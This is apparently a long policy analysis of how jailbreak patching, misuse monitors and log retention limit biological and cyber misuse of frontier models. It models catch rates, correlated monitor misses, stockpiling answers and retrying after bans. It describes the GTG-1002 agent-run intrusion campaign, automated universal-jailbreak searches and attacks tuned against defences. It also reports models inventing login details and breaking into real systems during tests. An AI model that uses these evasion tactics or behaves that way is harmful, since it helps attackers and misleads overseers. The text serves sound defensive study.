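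Anterola and colleagues would want auditors to examine evidence that includes jailbreak resistance and how often attackers get past monitoring, but not how quickly a developer detects and patches a jailbreak. That speed would strongly affect whether a developer could reach such a target. If jailbreaks were the only way in, Pr(W > T) would have to be about 1.5%. The 30-day attack in the worked example is already close to that, but for the two-day attack the developer would have to notice each jailbreak within six hours on average. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to justify any numerical threshold.

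The 2026 model by Majumdar and Chavan does include time. It describes a race in which an attacker and a defender both search for the same weakness. If the defender finds it first, nothing happens. If the attacker does, the system stays compromised until the defender repairs it, and the chance that a compromise both occurs and lasts longer than a time t is

p × e^(−μt)

where p is the chance that the attacker wins the race and μ is the speed of repair. A defender can therefore spend money on making compromises rarer, by searching harder, or on making them shorter, by repairing faster.

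In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical cases, two defenders have the same 58% chance of suffering a compromise, but one repairs 2.3 times as fast, which cuts the expected time under compromise from 0.58 to 0.25 units. They count this as a clear improvement because they assume that the defender's loss is proportional to the time under compromise, as it is with fraud. Putting required access times into their formula shows that the benefit depends on how long an attack needs access. Faster repair lowers the chance of success from 8% to 0.6% for an attack that needs two units of time, but only from 53% to 46% for one that needs a tenth of a unit. The units and settings are illustrative, not fitted to data on real attacks.

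In their model, faster repair can also deter the attack. An attacker who expects the defender to close the weakness soon has less to gain from searching for it, and gives up if the defender's search and repair are together fast enough. This depends on another assumption, that the attacker earns a steady income while the weakness stays open, as a fraud ring does. Someone who wants only a few answers gains nothing from extra days of access, and so has little reason to give up until repair becomes faster than the attack itself.

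## How much help an attack needs and how fast a jailbreak supplies it

Nobody has measured how long a real weapons project would need access to a model. The evidence consists of rough guesses about how many queries a project would need, trials in which volunteers did harmless biology with a model's help, and specialists' ratings of plans drafted with a model's help. Cyberattacks are easier to study, because an AI agent can attempt a whole intrusion on a test network.

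### Five minutes of advice or many hours

To estimate how many queries a biological weapons attack would need, Redwood Research assumes a small team without top expertise that gets stuck while making the weapon, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo perhaps did. It also assumes that a model would help by supplying many hours of advice that human experts would refuse to give. The team would then need at least hundreds of queries and possibly thousands. If five minutes of advice were enough, the estimate would be far too high.

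The tolerance for cybercrime is perhaps 100,000 queries because thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for pay. A model that isn't vastly better than they are adds to the damage mainly by making their labour cheaper, which takes many queries. The essay dates from the time of Claude 2 and GPT-4, when no model could carry out a long intrusion by itself.

The essay's footnote describes two ways that 1 to 30 very good answers might be dangerous. The model might come up with really good high-level ideas for an attack, or it might act as a much better search engine and point the attacker to the ideal online source. Later evidence is relevant to both possibilities.

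### Eight weeks with an unfiltered model

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of what novices can do in a laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone with harmless materials on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The rest could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

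The models ran without safety classifiers, so the group with models had roughly the same access as a novice using a jailbreak that nobody patched for eight weeks. This access made no measurable difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 each over the 37 sessions that people attended on average. This is within Redwood Research's range of hundreds to thousands, yet about 95% of these novices did not finish a simplified exercise. Heavier users were not measurably more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for the team to check. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of how much help someone got.

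The models did help with parts of the work. Of the people who had them, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the team tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest decrease in the likelihood of success to more than a 2.5-fold increase.

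The interval is wide because so few people finished. The team had planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates it saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, so a failure to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists.

The trial is even weaker as evidence about 2026. Participants had four hours of training in how to use the models, which are now more than a year old, and 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models.

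The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps into one project. These tasks would make a real attempt harder, but a model might help with some of them more than it helps with pipetting. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design.

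### Help that takes hours

Novices gain much more on problems they can solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to mid-2025 models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Experts had also answered four of the question sets, and the novices with models outscored them on three, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question and no AI. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests a more skilled user could have got more help in the same time. Nearly 90% of the novices with models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards.

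One virology design task was an exception. Novices scored 0.53 with models and 0.58 without. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper behind the task, and they suspect this meant participants only had to read the right source rather than find it. If so, much of a model's help with such a task is in finding the paper, which might take only an answer or two. That would support the search-engine version of Redwood Research's worry. But the task had other faults, including missing instructions and some refusals by the models, so the result is inconclusive.

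People with more training can do a lot of planning in a short time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes an exercise with Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with some safeguards lifted for vetted partners. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease outscored all three teams that had one.

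When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with the newer Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. Both exercises involved only a few teams, and the graders estimated the time saved because nobody timed a team working without AI.

Sixteen hours is two working days. In the worked example with an average window of eight days, an attacker had an 87% chance of finishing a two-day task before the patch arrived. If planning a weapon resembles planning a crop defence, a patch would usually arrive after a trained team had finished its plan.

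Anthropic's earlier tests measured this kind of quick help. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), the company gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues write that such trials found notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The company's main argument for those safeguards assumes that an attacker needs a model for weeks or months, but the trials that helped prompt them measured help people could get in two days. The trials used a written plan as a proxy for a longer project, and Hong's trial shows how much can go wrong between the plan and the result.

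### What one answer is worth to an expert

The published tests provide little direct evidence about single answers. Anthropic states that it studies whether a model can help someone through long, multi-step tasks, rather than threats that involve one prompt and one response. In its chemistry tests of Mythos 5, the model gave more help to people with more scientific expertise and more skill at drawing answers out of it.

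The participants Anthropic classed as non-experts in those tests had doctorates. They mostly reported moderate uplift and felt that the model had made up for expertise they lacked. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It thinks the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability to make such weapons.

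Experts need to ask fewer questions, partly because they know what to ask. When Anthropic had its science fellows try to plan an attack with Mythos 5.1, the fellows found they had to use their subject knowledge to phrase questions that produced useful answers. Their plans were still only marginally feasible because of gaps in the procedures and practical arrangements.

A trained person also notices wrong answers. Mythos 5.1 made tenfold or larger scaling errors, gave figures that turned out to be guesses, and dismissed real obstacles until someone objected. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them into the next step. For a novice, each uncaught error can lead to a failed experiment and then more questions about why it failed.

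The difference grows with the length of the project. Suppose each answer has a 90% chance of being correct. Someone who needs thirty answers, and cannot tell good ones from bad, has a 4% chance that all of them are right. The novice can recover by troubleshooting, but that takes further access to the model.

Finally, an expert who has solved everything else may be missing only one piece, which a narrow jailbreak could supply in ten minutes. The model's contribution is hardest to establish in this case, because someone that capable might solve the problem anyway with more time or a colleague's help. Anthropic says Mythos 5 made the company's own protein designers about ten times as fast at parts of drug design. Greater speed is real uplift, but an attacker who can wait gains less from it than from the removal of an obstacle that would have ended the project.

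The red-team ratings offer some evidence on whether models give the decisive insights that Redwood Research imagines in its footnote. Anthropic asks outside experts to score a model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means crucial insights that few people could provide. As of September 2026, no expert had given any model a 4. Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists put it level with a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0. Both experts and generalists found that it rarely produced new ideas and kept returning to the same design.

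A model therefore looks less likely to supply a brilliant idea than to pick out a good source or fill a gap. But several reviewers of the earlier Mythos 5 said it gave design help that "few people could provide on demand", within the limits of published knowledge, and Anthropic thinks it may already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas. Anthropic also runs the tests itself, and a few sessions with a small panel of experts could easily miss an insight that would help a particular attacker with a specific problem.

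### Asking everything at once

An attacker who expects a patch can ask every question on the first day, save the answers and do the practical work later. They then need access for one long session instead of the whole project.

The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues cannot represent an attacker who stockpiles answers, because it caps the number of useful answers per day. The paper advises developers to set that cap as high as any stage of the project requires. For a stockpiler, the busiest stage is the first day, and the cap would have to be as high as the number of questions they can think of.

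Attackers can stockpile only some of the answers they need, because many questions arise only when an experiment fails. In Hong's trial, 60 per cent of the participants with access to models uploaded images for analysis, and images of an experiment are available only once it is under way. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that much of what they lacked was hard to store as text.

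The trial also shows that early answers can be wrong. In the DNA-assembly task, participants with access to models made their first request for materials sooner than those without, but they were no better at choosing the correct ones. A stockpile of answers on that task would have contained many of the same mistakes, and a novice would have discovered them only after the jailbreak had stopped working.

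The more questions an attacker can foresee, the less he is delayed by jailbreaks that work only on some days. Suppose a project raises 30 questions, one after every four days of laboratory work, so that it takes 120 days with constant access to a model. The attacker starts on a day when a jailbreak works and saves answers to all the questions he can foresee. Each remaining question has to wait for another day when a jailbreak works. If jailbreaks work on one day in five, at random, the average wait is four days. If they work on one day in ten, it is nine. Those two rates are the ends of the range that Anthropic expected for strong public jailbreaks, but the project's number of questions and timing are invented.

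| Share of questions foreseen | Questions left for later | Added delay, one day in five | Added delay, one day in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 120 days | 270 days |
| Half | 15 | 60 days | 135 days |
| 80% | 6 | 24 days | 54 days |
| All | 0 | None | None |

An attacker who foresees none of the questions needs up to 390 days instead of 120, and some attackers would give up before then. One who foresees 80% of them needs at most 174. Patching therefore delays this attacker but doesn't stop him, and the delay depends on how many questions he fails to foresee. The calculation assumes that the attacker does nothing useful while waiting and has no private jailbreak, which favours the developer, and that every answer is right, which favours the attacker.

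Nobody has measured what share of the questions a novice could foresee. A model can suggest common problems in advance, but the user still has to recognise which one has occurred. Someone with training can foresee more of the questions and diagnose more of the failures, so stockpiling helps experts most, although they also need the fewest answers.

### Intrusions by agents

Cyberattacks lack the slow practical stage that limits how much stockpiling helps. When a command fails, an agent gets the error within seconds and tries something else, so it can fit weeks of trial and error into one session.

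AISI has tested this with a simulated 32-step attack on a network, which would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10 in May. With only ten attempts each, the difference could be due to chance, but both results show that a model can sometimes carry out a long intrusion from beginning to end. Mythos 5 scored modestly higher than Mythos Preview on Anthropic's own cyber tests.

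Even at human speed, an agent that worked without breaks would finish a 20-hour attack in less than a day. In the worked example, a patch takes one day, so the attack would finish before the patch even if the developer noticed the jailbreak the moment the agent started. Repeated attempts also raise the odds of success. At a 30% success rate, three independent attempts give a 66% chance of at least one success, and at 60% they give 94%. A real target may be harder to attack, because its staff could notice the first failed attempt and respond.

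The best-known real case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic labelled GTG-1002 and described in November 2025. The company attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for only a few decisions. At its busiest, the AI made thousands of requests, often several a second. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it identified them.

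Everything publicly known about how the AI performed in this campaign comes from Anthropic, the company that sells it. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes overstated its findings or invented login details, so the operators had to check its results. The group was skilled and well funded, and might have broken into the same organisations without AI by using more people. Even so, some of the intrusions succeeded before Anthropic shut the operation down, although misuse of a model is rarely more conspicuous than this.

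The campaign fits Redwood Research's view that AI adds to cybercrime by replacing labour, but it makes the tolerance of 100,000 queries look less safe. If an intrusion takes 5,000 requests, 100,000 would cover twenty intrusions. Twenty break-ins at small firms might stay below the essay's limit of $100 million in damage, but one at a hospital network or a bank could exceed it. Since a single agent could use all 100,000 queries within days, a developer would also have to detect the rising total almost immediately.

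Unlike a person collecting answers, an agent needs the model until the last step, and each of its requests gives a classifier another chance to block it. If the safeguards cut it off at step 20 of 32, the attack stops there unless the operators can continue by hand or with another model. An espionage group probably could, but a novice who had relied on the agent for everything would have access to part of a network and little idea of what to do next.

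## Detecting an attacker who asks little

A monitor can detect an attacker only when the attacker sends a request. If it flags each harmful request with a probability of 5%, the first flag comes after 20 harmful requests on average. At its busiest, the agent in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign would have sent 20 within seconds. A person who asks two harmful questions a week would take ten weeks, and one who needs only ten answers will more likely than not finish without a flag. Once that person stops, the monitor has no more traffic to check, and the detection lag continues until something else exposes the jailbreak.

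Detecting misuse can take far longer than stopping it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. A few workers at outside data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, the credential that lets software call a model, and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. The access had been open for several weeks when an outside tip alerted Anthropic, which contained the breach within 90 minutes. Even an instant repair would have shortened the exposure by no more than those 90 minutes. The workers used a key rather than a jailbreak, but the same reasoning applies to jailbreaks.

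### A hundred chances or three

Redwood Research has calculated how reliable a monitor needs to be. In its example, specialists can read the most suspicious 0.1% of requests to a biology service, an attacker needs 100 answers, and the monitor has a 5% chance of catching each harmful request. The chance of at least one catch in n requests is 1 − 0.95^n, or 99.4% for 100 requests. A weak monitor is good enough here because one catch lets the company ban the user and call the FBI.

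The same monitor does much worse against an attacker who needs fewer answers. The last column of the table gives the catch rate per request needed for a 95% chance of catching the attacker.

| Harmful requests | Chance of at least one catch at 5% each | Catch rate needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 3% |
| 30 | 78.5% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 26% |
| 3 | 14% | 63% |
| 1 | 5% | 95% |

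Even the 99.4% figure overstates the protection, because it counts a catch on the 95th request as a success, when the attacker already has nearly all the help. The chance of a catch in the first 50 requests is 92%. The user can also keep sending requests while a flagged one waits for a human to read it. Redwood Research suggests pausing users who have many requests in the queue, but someone who asks ten questions will have an average of only 0.5 requests there.

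Redwood Research also considers what happens if more than 200 people try. By its figures, the chance that at least one of 200 gets through is about 70%. It proposes that the AI company shut down the service or make the monitoring much more reliable if there are more than three open FBI investigations into weapons attempts using the model.

That rule works only if the monitor catches most attackers. If ten people each need three answers, the monitor catches one or two of them on average, with only a 4% chance of catching more than three. The service would probably stay open while eight or nine people got what they wanted. Such attempts do happen. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had found people trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. The detected cases alone don't show how many others there were. With a 14% catch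 rate, the company would miss about six three-question attackers for every one it found.

### The same mistake every time

The formula multiplies the chances together, which is correct only if the misses are independent. That is doubtful for jailbreaks, because an attacker who has found a way to hide one request from the monitor will use it on the next, and it will probably work again.

A monitor that catches no requests made with the most effective fifth of jailbreaks, and 6.25% of requests made with the rest, catches 5% on average. Over 100 requests it catches 80% of attackers, compared with 99.4% if it caught 5% of requests with every jailbreak. The share who escape is therefore 20% instead of 0.6%, and it is still 20% after 10,000 requests.

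Correlated mistakes barely change the chance of catching an attacker who needs three answers. It falls from 14.3% to 14.1%, because the monitor gains little from repetition over so few requests. Correlated mistakes therefore reduce detection most in the case that seemed safest, where a novice needs months of advice and gives the monitor a hundred chances.

The problem also gets worse with time. If people use each jailbreak for 30 requests and the developer patches every jailbreak the monitor catches, those that defeat the monitor completely go from a fifth of the original set to 63% of those still working.

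Redwood Research recognises that its scheme fails if a user can consistently get past the monitors. It proposes an ensemble of monitors that differ in the underlying model, the training data and the part of the exchange they examine. Some would see only the request, some only the answer, and some a version with random parts removed or reworded. A disguise that gets past one monitor might then fail against another. However, a monitor that sees less of the exchange is less accurate at its ordinary job.

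Redwood Research would test the scheme with several red teams that include both biologists and specialists in language models. Each team would have to be very likely to be caught before completing a moderate number of varied harmful requests, for example 50. The number of teams matters more than the number of requests when detection is correlated across a team's requests. A single team with one jailbreak has an 80% chance of picking one that the monitor can detect, and would probably conclude that the monitoring works. With five teams using five different jailbreaks, there is a 67% chance that at least one team finds a jailbreak that the monitor misses.

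Monitors can also look at a user's history. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that checks on single requests can miss misuse that is visible across a series of them, and that detectors that keep a history show promise. However, an attacker who makes only three requests leaves these detectors very little history to examine.

### A few real alarms among millions

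Redwood Research's 0.1% figure is a share of the traffic on a separate biology service with identity checks. A general-purpose model has far more users. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people" within days of its launch.

Suppose 100 million people each send 30 requests in a month, and five of them are attackers who each ask ten harmful questions. A monitor that catches two or three of the 50 harmful requests, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would raise three million false alarms on the three billion requests. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take 250,000 hours, or about 1,560 full-time reviewers for the month. Only one alarm in 1.2 million would be real, so the average reviewer would see a real one every 52 years and might well dismiss it.

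With the same monitor and five attackers, a restricted service with 100,000 registered users would produce about 3,000 alarms a month. Two people could read them, and one in 1,200 would be real. Moving dangerous subjects to a smaller service therefore makes human review feasible without a better monitor, although it inconveniences legitimate biologists.

A developer can also use different thresholds for blocking a request and for sending it to a human reviewer. In Redwood Research's example, the company might review the most suspicious 0.2% of requests but refuse the top 2% or pass them to a weaker model. A mistaken block harms the user much less than a mistaken report to the police. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said its classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. For a service of that size, this could mean millions of sessions, far too many to investigate individually.

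### Someone harmless may find it first

The developer can stop an attacker without detecting them if someone else reveals the jailbreak, as Peng and colleagues hope well-meaning people who find jailbreaks will. If 50 curious people each send ten requests using the same technique, the monitor has 500 chances to catch it. With a 5% chance of detection per request, the monitor will probably catch the technique within the first few dozen requests, whoever sends them. Patching it then also stops the attacker who has asked only two questions.

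Someone who finds a jailbreak and means no harm may also report it. Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government had heard about it within three days of the model's release. Anthropic says it wants itself and its safety partners to be the first to find major jailbreaks.

Peng and colleagues also suggest that attackers may reveal themselves by trying the jailbreak on minor requests first. If someone sends 40 trial requests and then three harmful ones, the monitor has 43 chances to detect them instead of three, which raises the probability of detection from 14% to 89%. This holds only if the monitor looks for signs of jailbreaking as well as for dangerous subjects, because the trial requests may be on harmless subjects. Redwood Research's proposed monitor looks for both.

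Building a jailbreak usually leaves traces as well, since most attempts fail. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of an attack that relies on hundreds of slight variations of one request. Each variation might look harmless to a monitor that examines it alone, but the series stands out.

None of this helps against someone who already has a working jailbreak, keeps it private and uses it sparingly. If the attacker bought it, the failed attempts are in somebody else's account, perhaps from months earlier. With no trial requests and no hobbyists using the same technique, the chance of catching the attacker over three questions is back to 14%, or zero if the jailbreak also defeats the monitor. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said it aimed to catch jailbreaks "before they are used at scale". That aim suits a fraud ring, which has to use its jailbreak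 at scale, but doesn't cover an attacker who asks only three questions.

The hope also depends on harmless finders looking where attackers look, which matters more than how many finders there are. Before the launch, outside bounty hunters spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, while AISI made progress towards one in a brief period of testing. A developer worried about well-funded attackers therefore needs testers who are equally skilled, because hobbyists may never find the jailbreaks that such attackers use.

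### Searching old traffic

When a developer learns about a jailbreak, it can protect against future use, but it needs records to look for people who have already used it. Anthropic gives this as a reason for keeping Fable 5 data for 30 days, which it says allows it to "research and mitigate jailbreaks". The rule mainly affects business customers who previously had an agreement that Anthropic would keep no data, since the company already stored consumer conversations for safety purposes.

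Redwood Research suggests auditing recent requests that resemble a newly reported jailbreak. This is most valuable when the jailbreak has defeated the monitor, because the developer now knows what to look for and can recheck requests that the monitor passed. A search for one known technique also matches much less innocent traffic than a search for anything suspicious. If the jailbreak was public, though, the matches may include requests from thousands of curious people, and reviewers will have to tell them from attackers by what they asked for.

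Anthropic has searched on this scale, though because of its own mistake rather than a jailbreak. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking had also turned off the logging of flagged traffic, so the company had to search the raw transcripts.

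Claude Sonnet 5 checked every message people had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, fewer than one for every 100,000 exchanges. Most of these transcripts came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

A second automated reader can therefore cut the number of flagged conversations enough for a small team to read them, which makes the three million false alarms in the earlier example less daunting. But the published figures do not show how many harmful conversations the model overlooked, and since the filters were off, nobody needed to disguise a request. Anthropic concluded that other unknown gaps of this kind were now more likely. Rep. Casar, a US congressman, raised a similar question after the company reviewed 141,006 runs and reported three incidents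 in which its models broke into real systems during tests. He asked whether Anthropic could affirm that there were no others.

The contractor search also covered eleven months of transcripts. If Anthropic had kept them for only 30 days, it would already have deleted about ten months of them. Under the Fable 5 rule, the company deletes data after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged it, an investigation needs it, or the law requires the company to keep it. The company is therefore most likely to delete the requests that its monitor missed.

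How much this matters depends on how soon the jailbreak comes to light. Suppose an attacker asks everything on one day, and the delay before discovery is exponentially distributed, as in the earlier worked example. With a mean delay of seven days, the requests have a 99% chance of still being on file when the developer starts looking. With a mean of six months, which is more plausible for a private jailbreak, the chance is 15%. An attacker who spreads ten questions over six months has only one or two on file at any time.

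Keeping data for longer would help, but customers already object to 30 days. Anthropic says its employees cannot read the stored conversations unless a system has flagged them for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. Only a small group of approved reviewers has access, through tools that prevent copying, and a tamper-proof log records each use. These controls limit snooping by staff, but a court can still demand stored records and a thief can still steal them. In 2025 a court hearing the New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that users had erased. Metz's Bloomberg article *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes Anthropic's admission that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow it.

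Anthropic and OpenAI have both looked for ways to search traffic without holding it. Under the system Anthropic announced in September 2026, business customers can keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Metz reports that Anthropic's software will scan the data from time to time. If the software finds something, the customer receives the details, while Anthropic receives an alert but cannot open the data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, in which OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the suspected misuse.

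This arrangement suits a bank with a rogue employee or a stolen password, because the bank wants to know about the misuse. It works much less well if the attackers control the account, because only they can read the flagged text and the alert may warn them. The developer would then have to decide whether to ban them based on little more than a label. Until its system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5 for their internal applications with no data retention, so if one of them misuses a jailbreak in that period, there may be no records to search.

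Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that detection requires data that the company can correlate "across time and accounts". If an attacker divides ten questions among five accounts, the chance that the monitor catches at least one question is still 40%, but the resulting ban closes only one account unless the developer can connect it to the others. The developer can find every account that used a known technique without knowing that they belong to the same person, but needs to connect the accounts to find a suspicious pattern of questions spread across them. Connecting them is easier if the developer has checked users' identities and harder if the records are stored in different customers' clouds, and a developer cannot search a competitor's logs at all.

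## How well a patch holds once a jailbreak has been seen

A patch usually lowers a jailbreak's success rate without bringing it to zero, and an attacker can alter the jailbreak and try again. If the altered version works, that attacker can still misuse the model, however quickly the developer patched the original. The worked example did not account for this, because it assumed that nobody could use the jailbreak after the patch.

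### The 2024 benchmark

Peng and colleagues tested rapid response with a benchmark called RapidResponseBench. They used six families of jailbreak, ranging from single disguised requests to multi-turn conversations, against GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B. The same input classifier screened requests to all three models. For each family, the team also prepared an altered version and kept it out of the training data, to represent attackers who modify a jailbreak after a patch.

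"Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples" compared five ways of responding to a jailbreak. A developer could retrain the classifier, train a simpler statistical filter, write text-matching rules, show the classifier the most similar known attacks whenever it checks a request, or add a safety reminder to the user's prompt.

All five depend on proliferation, in which a language model writes variations on each observed jailbreak. The team had the model make 1,000 attempts per family. Some were useless because the model garbled the attack or lost the harmful request, but the quantity still helped. With one observed example per family and no variations, attacks got past the retrained classifier 12% of the time, averaged over the original and altered versions. With the full set of variations, this fell to about 1.3%. Using a stronger model to write the variations also helped,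 though less consistently.

Retraining the classifier worked best. With one example from each family, it cut the success rate of the original attacks by 99.6% and of the altered versions by 93.6%. These are relative reductions, so an attack that had worked half the time would still work 0.2% of the time in its original form and 3.2% in its altered form. Text-matching rules also did well against the original attacks, but they lost much more of their effectiveness when the attacks changed.

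The test of altered attacks is easier on the defence than a real attacker would be. Peng and colleagues chose one alteration per family in advance, so no attacker adjusted to what the new classifier blocked. They acknowledge that attackers who know how a developer responds might design jailbreaks around it, and they call for more research on this. The benchmark also assumes that the developer can recognise harmful answers afterwards, which guarantees a correctly labelled example to learn from, but a jailbreak that the developer never notices provides no such example.

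### What a few per cent means to someone who can retry

The formula for a monitor's chance of at least one catch also gives an attacker's chance of at least one success. If attempts are independent and each succeeds 1.3% of the time, the attacker has a 50% chance after 53 attempts and a 95% chance after 229. A program can send that many requests within minutes.

The developer may notice failed attempts and close the account. The last two columns of the table assume a 5% risk of a ban for each failure and no risk for each success.

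| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance of one answer | Chance of an answer before the first ban | Average bans per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 24 | 73% | 0.4 |
| 3.2% | 93 | 40% | 1.5 |
| 1.3% | 229 | 21% | 3.8 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 4% | 25 |

On these assumptions, a patch that lowers the success rate from 12% to 1.3% makes attackers lose about ten times as many accounts for each answer. A fraud ring that needs 5,000 answers would lose about 19,000 accounts, which would probably put it out of business. Someone who needs three answers would lose about eleven. Replacing eleven accounts is a nuisance if each takes only an email address, but a serious obstacle if each requires a verified identity.

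A developer could make jailbreaking harder by banning users after a single blocked request, but this would also ban many innocent people whose requests fell within the safety margin.

Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a test in which an automated attacker tried to make Gemini 4, which was sorting security alerts, dismiss genuine attacks as harmless. The attacker succeeded in 17% of cases on the first attempt, and three further attempts added nothing. Four independent attempts with that success rate would have reached about 53%. With only 28 cases the figures are rough, but they suggest that an attacker who keeps trying similar things soon stops making progress. The paper also points out that repeated probing gives the defender a signal to look for.

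The attacker benefits if a version of the jailbreak that works once keeps working. The benchmark's 1.3% is an average, so every attack may have a small chance of success, or a few versions may nearly always get through. In the first case, the attacker would incur 38 bans to get ten answers at the rates in the table. In the second, the attacker would lose about four accounts while searching and could then use the working version to get all ten answers, unless the developer noticed and patched it first.

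*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) shows that a jailbreak can take much more effort to find than to use. The team, mostly at AISI, built an automated search that found universal jailbreaks for the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and for GPT-5's input classifier. The first search took 660,000 queries and cost $330, and the second took 800,000 and cost $210. The jailbreaks also worked on questions not used in the search.

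Money was the smallest obstacle to the searches. Developing the method took months of research. The searches also set off many flags, and the team ran them on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. Davies and colleagues think the companies would probably have closed ordinary accounts. If one query in ten had drawn a flag, and Anthropic had closed each account after 100 flags, the first search would have used up 660 accounts. The team therefore recommends that developers monitor patterns across many requests as well as checking each one. This could catch the search, but probably not someone who later buys the finished jailbreak.

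### Attackers who study the defence

A classifier trained on past attacks may still fail against an attacker who can test it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally been published with attack success rates near zero. They tuned their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

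Three of the twelve defences resemble a patch, because their developers had trained a model on known attacks. One of these let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of the tuned ones. Four others were separate detectors, like the classifiers that AI companies use. Attacks got past three of these more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants, who together broke every defence they faced.

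Most of these defences guard against *prompt injection*, in which an outsider plants text that makes a model set aside its instructions, rather than against jailbreaks. The two aimed mainly at jailbreaks did no better. But the attackers had large computing budgets and could see the detectors' confidence scores, which a commercial service would normally hide. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They also left each defence unchanged after the attack succeeded, whereas a developer using rapid response would patch it again.

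Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, tested a system that keeps patching. After each conversation, a language model judges whether the attack succeeded. If it did, the system writes a general rule describing what went wrong. In later conversations, it adds the relevant rules to the model's instructions. This takes no retraining, so the fix is ready for the next request.

Le and colleagues used two automated attackers that revise their prompts after each failure. Against an unprotected DeepSeek V4 Flash, the attackers obtained 98% and 50% of the forbidden answers. With Llama Guard 3, a fixed classifier, these rates were 97.9% and 39.9%. With the self-updating rules, they were 17.8% and 7.8%.

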